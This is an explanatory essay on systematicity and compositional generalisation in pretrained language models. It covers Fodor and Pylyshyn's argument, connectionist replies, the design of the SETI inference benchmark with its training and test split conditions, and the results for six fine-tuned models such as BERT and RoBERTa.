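# Systematicity and compositional generalisation in pretrained language models: what out-of-distribution inference tests show

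## What is systematicity, and what would show it in a language model?

Systematicity means that a system that can handle some combinations of known parts can also handle structurally related ones. A person who understands "Ann loves Bob" also understands "Bob loves Ann", without learning it separately. Since the late 1980s, philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued over whether artificial neural networks can be systematic, and whether anything about the networks would explain it. Researchers in natural language processing later turned the dispute into experiments. They train a network on some combinations of familiar words, phrases or inferences, then test it on combinations they held back. They call correct performance on these new combinations compositional generalisation. Many of the experiments on inference use pretrained language models such as BERT and T5, and test whether a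 model that has learned two inferences separately can chain them.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The term "systematicity" comes from an attack on connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units and weighted connections. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that the ability to understand some sentences is "intrinsically connected" to the ability to understand certain others. They asked the reader to imagine learning English from an enormous phrase book. Someone could memorise the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry stands alone. No native speaker's knowledge has gaps like that. Vocabulary does work like a phrase book (a person can know "cat" and not "deciduous conifer"), so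 systematicity concerns the mastery of syntax.

Fodor and Pylyshyn explained the difference by constituent structure. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and English allows a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase in that order, then anyone who has mastered the pattern can form "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". The same argument applies to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the mental representations behind the two thoughts must share their parts, as the two sentences do.

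Networks looked unable to explain this. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn considered, each node stands for one content and has no internal parts, whatever label the modeller gives it, so the node for "P and Q and R" shares nothing with the node for "P and Q". A modeller can connect both nodes to the node for P, but can just as well connect only one. Such an architecture would permit a mind that infers "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" and from a version with four names, but not from a version with three. Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that such minds are not found, and that a theory of the mind ought to explain why.

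*The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reconstructs this as the objection that connectionism does not explain systematicity, even though some networks can be systematic. One can build a network that represents "John loves Mary" only if it can represent "Mary loves John", but one can equally build a network that violates this rule, so the connectionist framework leaves the regularity in human minds unexplained. A classical symbol system explains it because a single mechanical operation detaches a conjunct from any conjunction. Connectionists therefore seemed to face a dilemma. They could build networks that implement a symbol system, in which case the network would be only an account of the hardware, or they could do without symbols and leave systematicity unexplained.

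### The connectionist reply

Some critics denied that people are as systematic as claimed, especially in reasoning. Some evidence supports them. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2025) presents the case for structured mental symbols, but it also reports that people tend to accept invalid arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Human inference is therefore an imperfect standard for judging machines.

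The main reply, though, was that Fodor and Pylyshyn had picked the wrong kind of network. Their examples were localist, with one unit for each concept. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit is used in many concepts. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990), which began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, gave a general method for storing sentence structure in such patterns.

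In a toy example, the vector (1, 0) stands for Ann and (0, 1) for Bob. Adding them gives (1, 1), regardless of who loves whom. Smolensky's method also gives each role a vector, here (1, 0) for the lover and (0, 1) for the beloved. It multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector, which is called taking the tensor product, and then adds the resulting vectors together. Ann as lover becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and Bob as beloved becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), so "Ann loves Bob", leaving out the verb, is (1, 0, 0, 1). "Bob loves Ann" is (0, 1, 1, 0). The two sentences have the same words and roles but different vectors, and a network can recover the words and their roles from either vector. With longer vectors, every unit can contribute to the representation of every word.

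Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that structure hidden in such patterns could not guide any processing. Chalmers (1993) answered with an experiment in *Connectionism and compositionality*. He trained one network to compress 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passives into patterns of 13 numbers each. The active sentences were built from five choices for each of three slots. A second network learned from 75 pairs to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive. It produced the correct passive for all 50 remaining active sentences without first unpacking them into words. Converting passives to actives worked equally well.

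Chalmers explained that he held some sentences back because a second network trained on all 125 pairs might have been acting as a look-up table. Tests of language models hold out examples for the same reason. His test of systematicity was easy, however, because the compressing network had already trained on all 250 sentences, and with 75 of the 125 pairs in training, every word had almost certainly appeared in every slot. Chalmers himself remarked that people can learn the passive without meeting more than half of the possible sentences.

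Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that connectionists needed to show how systematicity could be a law of the mind, not just that it was possible. Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might also lack systematicity. He thought the relevant question was whether a network of the right kind develops it under any reasonable learning conditions. Porot and Mandelbaum still list as an open question whether learning models can approximate the compositionality of thought well enough. Experiments on a trained language model test only whether that network, after that training, handles new combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument already allows for a network that passes, and a failure would leave open what other training might achieve.

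### Systematicity, compositionality and productivity

Compositionality in the strict sense is a thesis about meaning in a language, whereas systematicity is a property of whoever or whatever uses the language. Writers often use "systematic" and "compositional" interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the traditional view that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole.

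The two are still connected. Understanding "John loves the girl" helps with "the girl loves John" only if "loves" contributes roughly the same meaning to both. Words in idioms don't keep their usual meanings, so knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with "the man kicked the bucket". Inference also depends on words keeping their meanings. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" changed its meaning between the premises, it would be hard to see why the conclusion follows.

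Productivity is the capacity to handle ever longer or deeper expressions, such as "John's daughter's daughter's daughter", without limit. Nobody lives long enough to display an unlimited capacity, so the claim that people have one rests on an idealisation, which many connectionists rejected. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore argued from systematicity instead, which requires only the everyday observation that people who understand one short sentence also understand its rearrangement.

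For a long time, experimenters tested one or another of these things and reported the result as a finding about "compositionality". Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) tried to separate them in *Compositionality decomposed*. They pointed out that the principle of compositionality alone excludes almost nothing, because even a system that treats each sentence as a single unbreakable part with its own meaning satisfies it. They instead proposed five tests of behaviour.

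| Property | What the tester checks | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Whether the model can combine parts that never occurred together in training | From "brown dog" and "black cat" to "brown cat" |
| Productivity | Whether the model copes with sequences longer than any in training | Short commands in training, long ones in the test |
| Substitutivity | Whether the output stays the same when a synonym replaces a word | An invented second name for a known operation |
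| Localism | Whether the model works out the smaller parts first, whatever surrounds them | 14 − (2 + 3) treated as 14 − 5 |
| Overgeneralisation | Whether the model, during training, applies a general rule to exceptions | A child's "goed" for "went" |

In the last row, an error counts as a good sign because a learner who misapplies a rule must have learned one. The tests are separate, so a model can pass some and fail others. For example, a model that correctly chains two unfamiliar steps may still be unable to chain five, which would be a failure of productivity.

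Hupkes and colleagues also pointed out that a model that gets anything right outside its training set must have recombined something. They thought it more useful to ask whether the parts and rules it uses are the ones that underlie the data.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and three kinds of model

The pretrained models in the inference experiments are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits text into words or pieces of words, represents each piece as a vector, and repeatedly updates every vector with information from the others. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of ordinary text, which needs no human labels. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained weights using labelled examples of one task. The model has therefore already been trained on a great deal of English before fine-tuning begins, and the experimenter controls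 only the labelled examples.

BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT are encoder-only models. During pretraining, they learn to predict missing words in a passage from the context on both sides. RoBERTa keeps BERT's design but was trained for longer on more text, while ALBERT saves memory by using the same weights in every layer. None of them is built to write text. For a yes-or-no task, engineers usually add a small output layer that converts the encoder's final vectors into a label.

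T5 and BART are encoder-decoder models, in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder produces the output one piece at a time. They were pretrained largely to repair damaged text. T5 treats every task as text production, so it answers a classification question by writing out the label as a word. GPT-2 is a decoder-only model. It was trained to predict the next piece of text from what came before, and the vector for each word can draw only on earlier words. All six models date from 2018 and 2019 and are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, most of which are decoder-only.

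### Natural language inference and the trouble with ordinary test sets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether a hypothesis sentence follows from a premise sentence. For example, "A boy is jumping into the water" entails "A kid is jumping into the water", but "A woman is smiling" does not entail "A man is smiling". These examples come from *SETI* (Fu and Frank, 2023), a set of tests for systematicity in inference. Many NLI datasets distinguish contradictions from pairs where the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, but *SETI* labels both as non-entailment.

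Pretrained models soon scored about as well as people on standard NLI benchmarks. Those benchmarks are in-distribution tests, in which the test pairs are new but come from the same source as the training pairs and share their regularities. Some of these regularities are shortcuts, surface cues that give the right answer without the intended reasoning. Fu and Frank cite studies that found models relying on word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and others that uncovered biases by leaving out the premise.

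In an example from Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021), *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, "Jo knows that Ann and Bob left" entails "Bob left". Changing "and" to "or" removes the entailment, although every word of the hypothesis still appears in the premise. If sentences of the "or" kind are rare in training, they will also be rare in an ordinary test set, so a model that answers "entailed" whenever the words overlap will do well on it.

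Low scores on natural text are also hard to interpret. Hupkes and colleagues note that a model may fail because its training data gave it too little reason to learn the rule, in which case the failure does not show whether the model could have learned it. The remedy is an out-of-distribution test, in which the experimenter chooses exactly which combinations appear in the training examples and tests the model on the ones left out.

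### Why inference is a good place to look

Inferences are well suited to testing systematicity because they can be chained: if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. Yanaka and colleagues build their chains from verbs that take a clause. A veridical verb such as "realise" commits the speaker to the truth of that clause, and "hope" does not. So "Someone realises that a boy is jumping into the water" entails "A boy is jumping into the water", which entails "A kid is jumping into the water". Each of those steps is a primitive inference, and the step from the first sentence to the last is a composite inference. If "hopes" replaces "realises", the composite inference no longer holds, although the step from "boy" to "kid" still does.

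A model that can combine steps needs to learn only the steps. Yanaka and colleagues paired 30 verbs with 1,000 sentence pairs, which gives 30,000 composite inferences. In principle, a model can work out all of them if it knows how each verb behaves and whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other. A model that cannot chain these steps must memorise all 30,000 cases. The number of cases grows rapidly with the length of the chain. With ten possible steps at each link, a chain of five links has 100,000 versions.

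A model would give evidence of systematicity if it had trained on the steps but on none of the tested chains, and still labelled those chains correctly and consistently, including the ones where word overlap points to the wrong answer. Scattered successes would be much weaker evidence, because a model that had memorised cases would show the kind of gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, such as drawing an inference for two names and for four but not for three.

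## How is a test of unseen inference combinations built?

SETI is easy to analyse because it has few parts. Fu and Frank combine two kinds of primitive inference into composite ones, then choose which inferences a model sees during fine-tuning and which they hold back for the test. This choice matters most, because a small change in what they hold back changes what a score means.

### The two primitives

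The first primitive is veridical inference, the step from "Someone realises that S" to S, where S can be almost any sentence. Fu and Frank use the same 30 verbs as Yanaka and colleagues. Fifteen are veridical, among them "know", "notice", "discover" and "admit", and fifteen are non-veridical, such as "hope", "believe", "claim" and "doubt". The verb alone determines the label, so the model must learn 30 facts about English verbs, many of which it may have already learned in pretraining.

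The subject of these sentences is always "someone", which gives readers less knowledge of the world to draw on than a more specific subject would. If the sentence were "The doctor believes that the leg is broken", many readers would conclude that the leg is broken, because doctors are usually right about injuries. Linguists had already used such bare sentences to study how verbs behave. *Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models* (2018) extended a collection of human judgements on sentences like "Someone knew that a particular thing happened".

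The second primitive, which Fu and Frank call natural inference, comes from SICK, an English dataset that Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) presented in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*. It has about 10,000 sentence pairs, which crowdworkers labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Its designers kept out idioms, names and telegraphic language, so the sentences are plain descriptions of everyday scenes. Some pairs differ by a word substitution ("boy" becomes "kid"), others by a change of structure, such as active to passive. Both kinds of change occur in the pair where "The woman is putting makeup on the man" entails "A man's face is being painted by a woman". The labels reflect what people accept as entailment, which is looser than logical entailment. For example, SICK counts "A person is combing the fur of a cat" as following from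 "A person is brushing a cat".

These two primitives suit the purpose because they are independent. The verb step depends on the verb, not on the content of S, while the SICK step depends on the content of two sentences and involves no verb of knowing or hoping. Any of the 30 verbs can therefore go in front of any SICK sentence, and the two separate answers always determine the correct answer to the composite.

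### From two steps to one composite inference

Each composite starts from a SICK pair, such as "A person is brushing a cat" and "A person is combing the fur of a cat". The first sentence follows "Someone" and a verb, with the tense adjusted if necessary, to form the premise "Someone sees that a person is brushing a cat". The second sentence is the hypothesis. A model that chains the steps has to supply the intermediate conclusion, that a person really is brushing a cat, because it appears only as a clause within the premise.

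The label then follows from a table with four rows, one for each combination of answers to the primitives.

| Row | Does the verb step hold? | Does the SICK step hold? | Is the composite entailed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Someone sees that a person is brushing a cat" / "A person is combing the fur of a cat" |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | "Someone sees that a woman is smiling" / "A man is smiling" |
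| 3 | No | Yes | No | "Someone doubts that a boy is playing a guitar" / "A kid is playing a guitar" |
| 4 | No | No | No | "Someone hopes that a woman is smiling" / "A man is smiling" |

The composite answer is "entailed" only if both steps hold, so the table is the truth table for "and". Each row is a composition rule that gives the composite answer for one combination of primitive answers.

Chaining entailments guarantees only row 1. If either step fails, the premise may still entail the hypothesis in another way. For example, "A boy is jumping" does not entail "Someone can see", but "Someone sees that a boy is jumping" does. The other three rows hold in practice because the hypotheses describe scenes of their own, and the words added to the premise, "someone" plus a verb, rarely entail anything about those scenes. Using such a bare frame therefore helps keep the labels correct for composites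 as well as for the verb step.

*Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI* (Fu and Frank, 2024) uses a version with three labels, which needs nine rows. In this later study, models learn the primitives one after the other. Verbs are positive ("manages to"), neutral ("tries to") or negative ("fails to"). A positive verb leaves the label of the natural inference unchanged. A neutral verb makes every composite neutral. A negative verb swaps entailment and contradiction but leaves neutral unchanged.

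Two of the nine rows are logically questionable. In one training example, "A man fails to catch his dog" is labelled as contradicting "A man catches his pet", but a man who fails to catch his dog may well catch his cat. SETI's two-label table avoids this problem because it has no negative verbs.

It has a different weakness in row 3. The labels follow the dictionary distinction between veridical and non-veridical verbs, which people don't always respect. Yanaka and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge 960 composites built to the same table. Their majority judgement matched the label at least 98.8% of the time in rows 1, 2 and 4, but only 44.9% of the time in row 3. Many of them seem to have accepted that a man was jumping off a wall when told only that someone believed he was. Ross and Pavlick (2019) had found the same tendency in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, with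 137 verb constructions in natural sentences. The class of a verb explained only about 11% of the variation in human ratings. The convention is defensible because a test of chaining needs labels that follow from the steps, but a wrong answer in row 3 may be the one many people would give.

The table also affects the balance of the data. If half of the verb steps and half of the SICK steps hold, only a quarter of the composites are entailments, and a model that always answered "not entailed" would score 75%. Fu and Frank balance their data by discarding surplus examples of the more common label (downsampling).

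### Conditions on the split

Building composites is the easy part. The experimenter must also divide the material between training and test, and Fu and Frank's 2024 paper states the requirements in terms of sets. Let V be the set of verb inferences and N the set of natural inferences. The set of possible combinations, C, is then V × N, every member of V paired with every member of N. A split must satisfy two conditions:

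- C_train ∩ C_test = ∅: no combination type occurs in both training and test.
- V_test ⊆ V_train and N_test ⊆ N_train: every primitive needed in the test occurred in training.

In one example, the model is tested on whether "A man tries to catch his dog" entails "A man catches his pet". The training data includes both parts of this inference, but never together. "Tries to" appears in a sentence about a girl and a stunt, and the step from dog to pet appears in a sentence about a man who fails to catch a dog.

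Without the first condition, the model could answer from memory. The second distinguishes a failure to combine inferences from a failure to learn one of them. A model that has never learned what "acknowledge" implies may fail on "Someone acknowledges that a boy is jumping" even if it chains inferences well. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) likewise holds that if some component of the test never occurred in training, one can still study how the model generalises, but the problem is no longer compositional.

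Some definitions add a third condition. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) requires R_test ⊆ R_train, where R is the set of composition rules. The model must therefore have seen every rule used in the test during training, and only the rule's application to these particular primitives may be new. Xiyan Fu is the first author of SETI and of both later papers, but only the 2026 definition includes this condition. The same score could therefore count as a compositional failure under one of Fu's definitions and not count as a measure of compositional generalisation under another.

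Whether a split can meet all three conditions depends on how finely V and N are divided. Suppose V contains just two types, veridical and non-veridical, and N contains just two, entailing and non-entailing. Then C has four members, which are the four rows of the truth table. Holding out a row for the test also removes its rule from training, so the first condition makes the third impossible. If V instead lists individual verbs and N lists individual SICK pairs, a split can meet all three conditions. For example, an experimenter can hold out "notice" with the boy and the guitar but keep "realise" with the same pair in training, so that row 1 is still represented. This choice accounts for most of the difference between SETI's easier and harder settings.

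In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can judge whether a model has recombined parts unless the tester specifies those parts and the contexts in which they occurred during training. They recommend a scale from the philosopher Robert Hadley (1994). Weak systematicity means handling familiar words in new combinations, as long as each word keeps a syntactic position it had in training. Quasi-systematicity extends this to embedded clauses, and strong systematicity covers words in positions they never occupied in training.

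By that measure, composites like SETI's are undemanding, because the verb always follows "someone" and the clause always follows "that". If training includes the verb step for the same sentence, the whole premise and the hypothesis are both familiar, and only their pairing is new. A model could pass such a test and still go wrong when a familiar phrase appears in an unfamiliar position.

The set conditions are all-or-nothing and do not account for frequency. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposes a graded version, in which the primitive elements are called atoms and their combinations compounds. If "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" are in training, then "Who produced Inception?" is a fair test question because it is a new compound of old atoms. In the paper's datasets, the atoms are the rules that generate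 the examples, so requiring every test atom to occur in training already covers rules. The graded version also requires atoms to be about as frequent in the test as in training, while the compounds should be as different as possible.

To measure both, they use the Chernoff coefficient, which compares two frequency distributions, p (training) and q (test), by summing p^α × q^(1−α) over all items. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no items in common, and the divergence is 1 minus the coefficient. For atoms they set α to 0.5. If there are two verbs and "realise" makes up 90% of the training examples and 50% of the test examples, the coefficient is √(0.9 × 0.5) + √(0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.89, and the divergence is 0.11. This split would fail because their limit is 0.02, even though it satisfies every condition on sets.

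For compounds they set α to 0.1, which makes it matter much more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often. If a test consists of a single compound, and we ignore the weighting they apply to overlapping compounds, the divergence is 1 when training never contains that compound. It drops to 0.37 when the compound makes up just 1% of training, so even a small share of leaked examples makes the test much less novel.

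*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance between a test image and the training data by counting how many relevant properties the image shares with its nearest neighbour in training. If training has small red cubes and the test has small blue cubes, two of three properties match. Across more than 5,000 trained image models, accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared properties. Nearly all the models were perfect on an in-distribution test, but none generalised properly when the test contained property values missing from training. The overlap can't vary in this way for a composite inference with two primitives, because a new combination of known parts can share one part with a training composite but never both. Chains of three or more steps would allow different degrees of overlap.

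### Three tasks, each in two settings

SETI's three tasks differ in their training data. In Task 1, the model trains only on primitives and is tested on composites. In Task 2, it trains on composites and is tested on other composites. In Task 3, it trains on both primitives and composites and is tested on new composites. Depending on the task, a model may have learned that "see" is veridical from the verb step alone, or it may have had to work this out from longer inferences in which "see" was only one part.

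Each task has an easier and a harder version, which Fu and Frank call the trivial and non-trivial settings. In Tasks 2 and 3, the third condition on splits distinguishes the two. In the trivial setting, the test combinations are new but their composition rule already appears among the training composites, whereas in the non-trivial setting the test composites come from a row of the truth table with no training examples.

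The six settings differ in their training data, so the same two test pairs can illustrate all of them. In the easier pair, "Someone sees that a boy is playing a guitar" entails "A kid is playing a guitar" (row 1). In the harder pair, "Someone sees that a woman is smiling" does not entail "A man is smiling" (row 2). Below, → marks entailment, ↛ marks non-entailment, and row 2 serves as the withheld rule.

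| Task | Version | Examples in training | Example in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primitives to composites | Easier | Someone sees that a boy is playing a guitar → A boy is playing a guitar. A boy is playing a guitar → A kid is playing a guitar. | Someone sees that a boy is playing a guitar → A kid is playing a guitar. |
| 1. Primitives to composites | Harder | Someone sees that a woman is smiling → A woman is smiling. A woman is smiling ↛ A man is smiling. | Someone sees that a woman is smiling ↛ A man is smiling. |
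| 2. Composites to new composites | Easier | Someone notices that a boy is playing a guitar → A kid is playing a guitar. Someone sees that a person is brushing a cat → A person is combing the fur of a cat. | Someone sees that a boy is playing a guitar → A kid is playing a guitar. |
| 2. Composites to new composites | Harder | Someone sees that a boy is playing a guitar → A kid is playing a guitar. Someone hopes that a woman is smiling ↛ A man is smiling. | Someone sees that a woman is smiling ↛ A man is smiling. |
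| 3. Mixture | Easier | Someone sees that a woman is smiling → A woman is smiling. Someone notices that a boy is playing a guitar → A kid is playing a guitar. | Someone sees that a boy is playing a guitar → A kid is playing a guitar. |
| 3. Mixture | Harder | Someone sees that a boy is playing a guitar → A boy is playing a guitar. Someone hopes that a woman is smiling ↛ A man is smiling. | Someone sees that a woman is smiling ↛ A man is smiling. |

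In the harder version of Task 2, the training data still includes all the primitives. "Sees" occurs with the guitar example, and the smiling woman example occurs with "hopes". The data lacks only examples that combine a veridical verb with a SICK pair in which entailment fails. It is debatable whether a model should be able to fill that gap without help.

Task 1 doesn't fit this scheme. Its training data contain no composites in either setting, so C_train is empty and the first condition holds automatically. R_train is also empty, so neither setting can satisfy the condition on rules. In their abstract, Fu and Frank describe the easier settings as ones where models have "encountered the knowledge of how to combine primitives". This is true of Tasks 2 and 3, but fine-tuning in Task 1 never supplies that knowledge, so a model that has it must have learned it in pretraining.

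So the difficulty in Task 1 has to come from the cases themselves. A model could learn the verb step and apply it to everything beginning with "Someone", regardless of the hypothesis. It would answer "entailed" after "sees" and "not entailed" after "hopes". These answers match rows 1, 3 and 4 of the truth table without any chaining, and are wrong only in row 2. A good score on the guitar example is therefore weak evidence of systematicity, and the smiling woman example is much more informative.

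### The in-distribution control

A model could score low on held-out combinations simply because the sentences are too hard, the labels are too noisy, the model is too small or the fine-tuning went wrong. To check for these causes, Fu and Frank run an in-distribution control. They mix a task's training and test data and split the mixture again, so that the same kinds of inference appear on both sides. The sentences, labels and model stay the same. If the model does well on this split and badly on the original one, bad data and insufficient capacity can't explain the difference, so it must be due to what the original training set left out. The comparison matters because the six models' accuracy was 40 to 100 percentage points lower when the composition rule was missing.

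Keysers and colleagues' measurements show that a random split removes almost all of the compositional challenge. On their two datasets, random splits had compound divergences of 0.000 and 0.047, compared with about 0.7 for the splits they designed to maximise divergence. A high score on the random-split control is therefore not evidence of chaining, since a model can reach it by recognising kinds of example it has already met.

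The control is also cleaner in some settings than in others. In the trivial setting of Task 2, the original and mixed splits both train the model on composites that follow the tested rules, so they differ mainly in whether the exact kinds of combination tested are new to the model. In Task 1, the original training set has no composites, so mixing gives the model both examples of the tested combinations and its first demonstration that primitives combine at all. An improvement on the mixed data can't show which of the two the model needed.

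The control also does not show that the model learned the primitives, so a separate check is needed before a failure can be blamed on combining them. Yanaka and colleagues set aside 10% of their primitive inferences for validation, and Fu and Frank (2024) added a task that tests recognition of the primitives on its own. If a model passes such a check and does well on the mixed data but still fails on the held-out composites, it has a problem with combining the primitives, because neither ignorance of them nor unsuitable data can explain the failure.

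## Which unseen combinations did six fine-tuned models get right?

Fu and Frank ran SETI on the "large" versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, T5, BART and GPT-2. The smallest, ALBERT, has 17 million parameters (adjustable weights), and the biggest, GPT-2, has 774 million. The harder version of Task 3 has two variants, so there are seven settings. Fu and Frank fine-tuned each model five times in each setting, with different random seeds, for a total of 210 runs, not counting the in-distribution controls. They report the results in plots and round figures, so the accuracies below are approximate.

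### Results in the seven settings

On the control, where training and test contain the same kinds of inference, accuracy was close to 100% in most settings. It was lower in Task 1 and in the harder version of Task 2, but still at least 80%, and it barely changed from run to run. All six models can therefore learn to label these sentences. The difference between the two versions of Task 2 is odd, because by Fu and Frank's definitions both divide up the same 63,240 composites, and mixing and re-splitting them at random should produce the same control. Fu and Frank don't explain the difference.

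Accuracy on the unseen combinations varied much more. The table uses the row numbers from SETI's truth table. Both steps hold in row 1, only the verb step in row 2, only the SICK step in row 3, and neither in row 4. The answer is "entailed" only in row 1.

| Setting | Composites in training | Composites in the test | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, easier | None | Rows 1 to 4, in familiar sentences | ALBERT and RoBERTa near the ceiling, the other four substantially lower |
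| Task 1, harder | None | Rows 1 to 4, in new sentences | Lower overall, with ALBERT and RoBERTa again well ahead |
| Task 2, easier | Rows 1 to 4 | Rows 1 to 4, with the kinds of SICK pair swapped | Comparable to the control |
| Task 2, harder | Rows 1 and 4 | Rows 2 and 3 | About 50% for all six models |
| Task 3, easier | Rows 1 and 2, with word substitutions | Rows 1 and 2, with active-passive changes | Comparable to the control |
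| Task 3, harder, verb variant | Row 1 | Row 3 | 100% |
| Task 3, harder, SICK variant | Row 1 | Row 2 | Poor |

The models succeeded most clearly on the easier version of Task 2. In its training data, veridical verbs such as "realise" always come with word substitutions ("boy" to "kid"), and non-veridical verbs such as "hope" always come with switches between active and passive. The test swaps these pairings, so "realise" appears with an active-passive switch for the first time. The models did about as well on these new combinations as on the control. They can't have relied on the verb alone, because that gives the wrong answer for "realise" whenever the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. If half of the active-passive pairs are entailments, relying on the verb would give the wrong answer on about one test item in seven.

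The easier version of Task 3 is weaker evidence, although the scores look equally good. Every verb in its training and test composites is veridical, so the words "Someone realises that" never affect the answer. A model could ignore them and treat "Someone realises that a man is driving a car" as "A man is driving a car". That would leave an ordinary active-passive pair, which it had trained on and could solve without combining anything.

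In the harder version of Task 2, the models train only on composites in which both steps hold or both fail, and are tested only on composites in which one step holds and the other fails. Fu and Frank had expected this version to be intractable. Accuracy fell to about 50% for every model in every run, however well the model had done in the easier version.

A model that has learned its training data well is more likely to score 50% by relying on one cue than by guessing between the two labels. All the test items have the same correct answer, "not entailed". A model that uses only the verb gets the "hope" items right and the "realise" items wrong, while one that uses only the SICK step does the reverse. The sizes of SETI's datasets imply that the two kinds of item are about equally common, so either strategy would score about 50%. Separate scores for rows 2 and 3 would show whether the models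 relied on one cue, but Fu and Frank give only the total.

The two variants of Task 3's harder version show how much a score can depend on which cue works. In the verb variant, the model trains on composites such as "Someone realises that a boy is jumping into the water", which entails "A kid is jumping into the water". It also trains on the verb step for "hope" and the other non-veridical verbs, where the answer is always "not entailed". The test then replaces "realises" with "hopes" in the composite. Row 3 is missing from training, yet the models scored 100%. Fu and Frank attribute this to a shortcut: the models could repeat the only answer they had seen with non-veridical verbs, without considering the step from "boy" to "kid". They call the result expected, although they had described the setting as challenging.

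In the SICK variant, the training composites are again all entailed and all contain veridical verbs, but the accompanying primitives are SICK pairs in which the first sentence does not entail the second, such as "A woman is smiling" and "A man is smiling". The test items combine a veridical verb with one of these pairs, as in "Someone realises that a woman is smiling" and "A man is smiling". A model that answers from the verb alone now gets every test item wrong.

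That is probably the source of the upper figure in Fu and Frank's range of losses, 40 to 100 percentage points. A model that loses 100 points scores near zero, which in a two-label task requires consistently wrong answers. The 100-point loss can't come from Task 2, where the models scored 50%, and is unlikely to come from Task 1, where a model would have to get all four rows wrong at once. The range also can't describe every harder setting, because the verb variant shows no loss.

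### Does success depend on knowing the composition rule?

Fu and Frank conclude that the models generalise well to unseen composites if they have learned how to combine primitives, and poorly if they haven't. Fu draws the same conclusion in a 2025 dissertation, *Understanding and Improving the Compositional Generalization Abilities of LLMs in Reasoning*. This conclusion fits the easier versions of Tasks 2 and 3, where the tested rows occur in training, and two of the three settings that withhold rows. The verb variant is an exception, but the shortcut explains it.

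Task 1 is a more serious exception, because ALBERT and RoBERTa nearly solved it without training on any composites. The other four models did much worse, even on the version Fu and Frank call trivial.

A model can't easily get a high score in Task 1 from a single cue. The easier version's 63,240 test items combine 2,108 SICK pairs with each of the 30 verbs, and a model would score about 75% by always answering "not entailed" or by looking only at the verb. ALBERT and RoBERTa scored near the ceiling, so they must have got most items right in row 1 and also in row 2, where the verb alone suggests the wrong answer.

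The harder version tests the same four rows with sentences that didn't appear among the primitives, so memory for particular sentences can't explain the models' results there either. For example, a model might train on the step from "A boy is jumping into the water" to "A kid is jumping into the water", then be tested on a composite about a boy playing in the mud. Its training included the change from "boy" to "kid", but not in that sentence.

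Scores were lower in the harder version, which Fu and Frank attribute to the unfamiliar sentences. But that version also has fewer training examples (1,203, compared with 3,366 in the easier one), which may explain part of the drop.

Whether RoBERTa applies the composition rules depends partly on its fine-tuning. It starts every setting with the same pretrained weights, so if those weights already let it reject the inference from "Someone realises that a woman is smiling" to "A man is smiling", it had that ability at the start of Task 2. Yet after training on 25,296 composites in the harder version of that task, it got half of the test wrong. Supposing that ALBERT and RoBERTa learned the rules in pretraining would therefore rescue the summary only if their failure in Task 2 could also be explained.

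The difference may come from how the training data present the two steps. In Task 1, the model sees each step on its own, in some examples where it holds and others where it fails. In the harder version of Task 2, it never sees either step alone, and the two always hold or fail together. A model gains nothing in that training from attending to both steps, so it may lose or bypass an ability it had before. This would explain how a model can do better with no composites than with thousands of unsuitable ones. It doesn't explain why only two of the six models nearly solved Task 1.

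It also doesn't fit easily with the later experiment in which Fu and Frank used three labels and nine composition rules. They trained RoBERTa on eight of the nine rows and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every row. With only one row missing, each class of verb still appeared with at least two kinds of SICK pair, so whether one step held no longer determined whether the other did. RoBERTa still labelled only 46.67% of the unseen composites correctly on average, although it got both of their primitives right 94.36% of the time.

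A model that always answered "neutral" would average about 56%, because that is the correct answer in five of the nine rows. This is higher than the score Fu and Frank call a decent performance.

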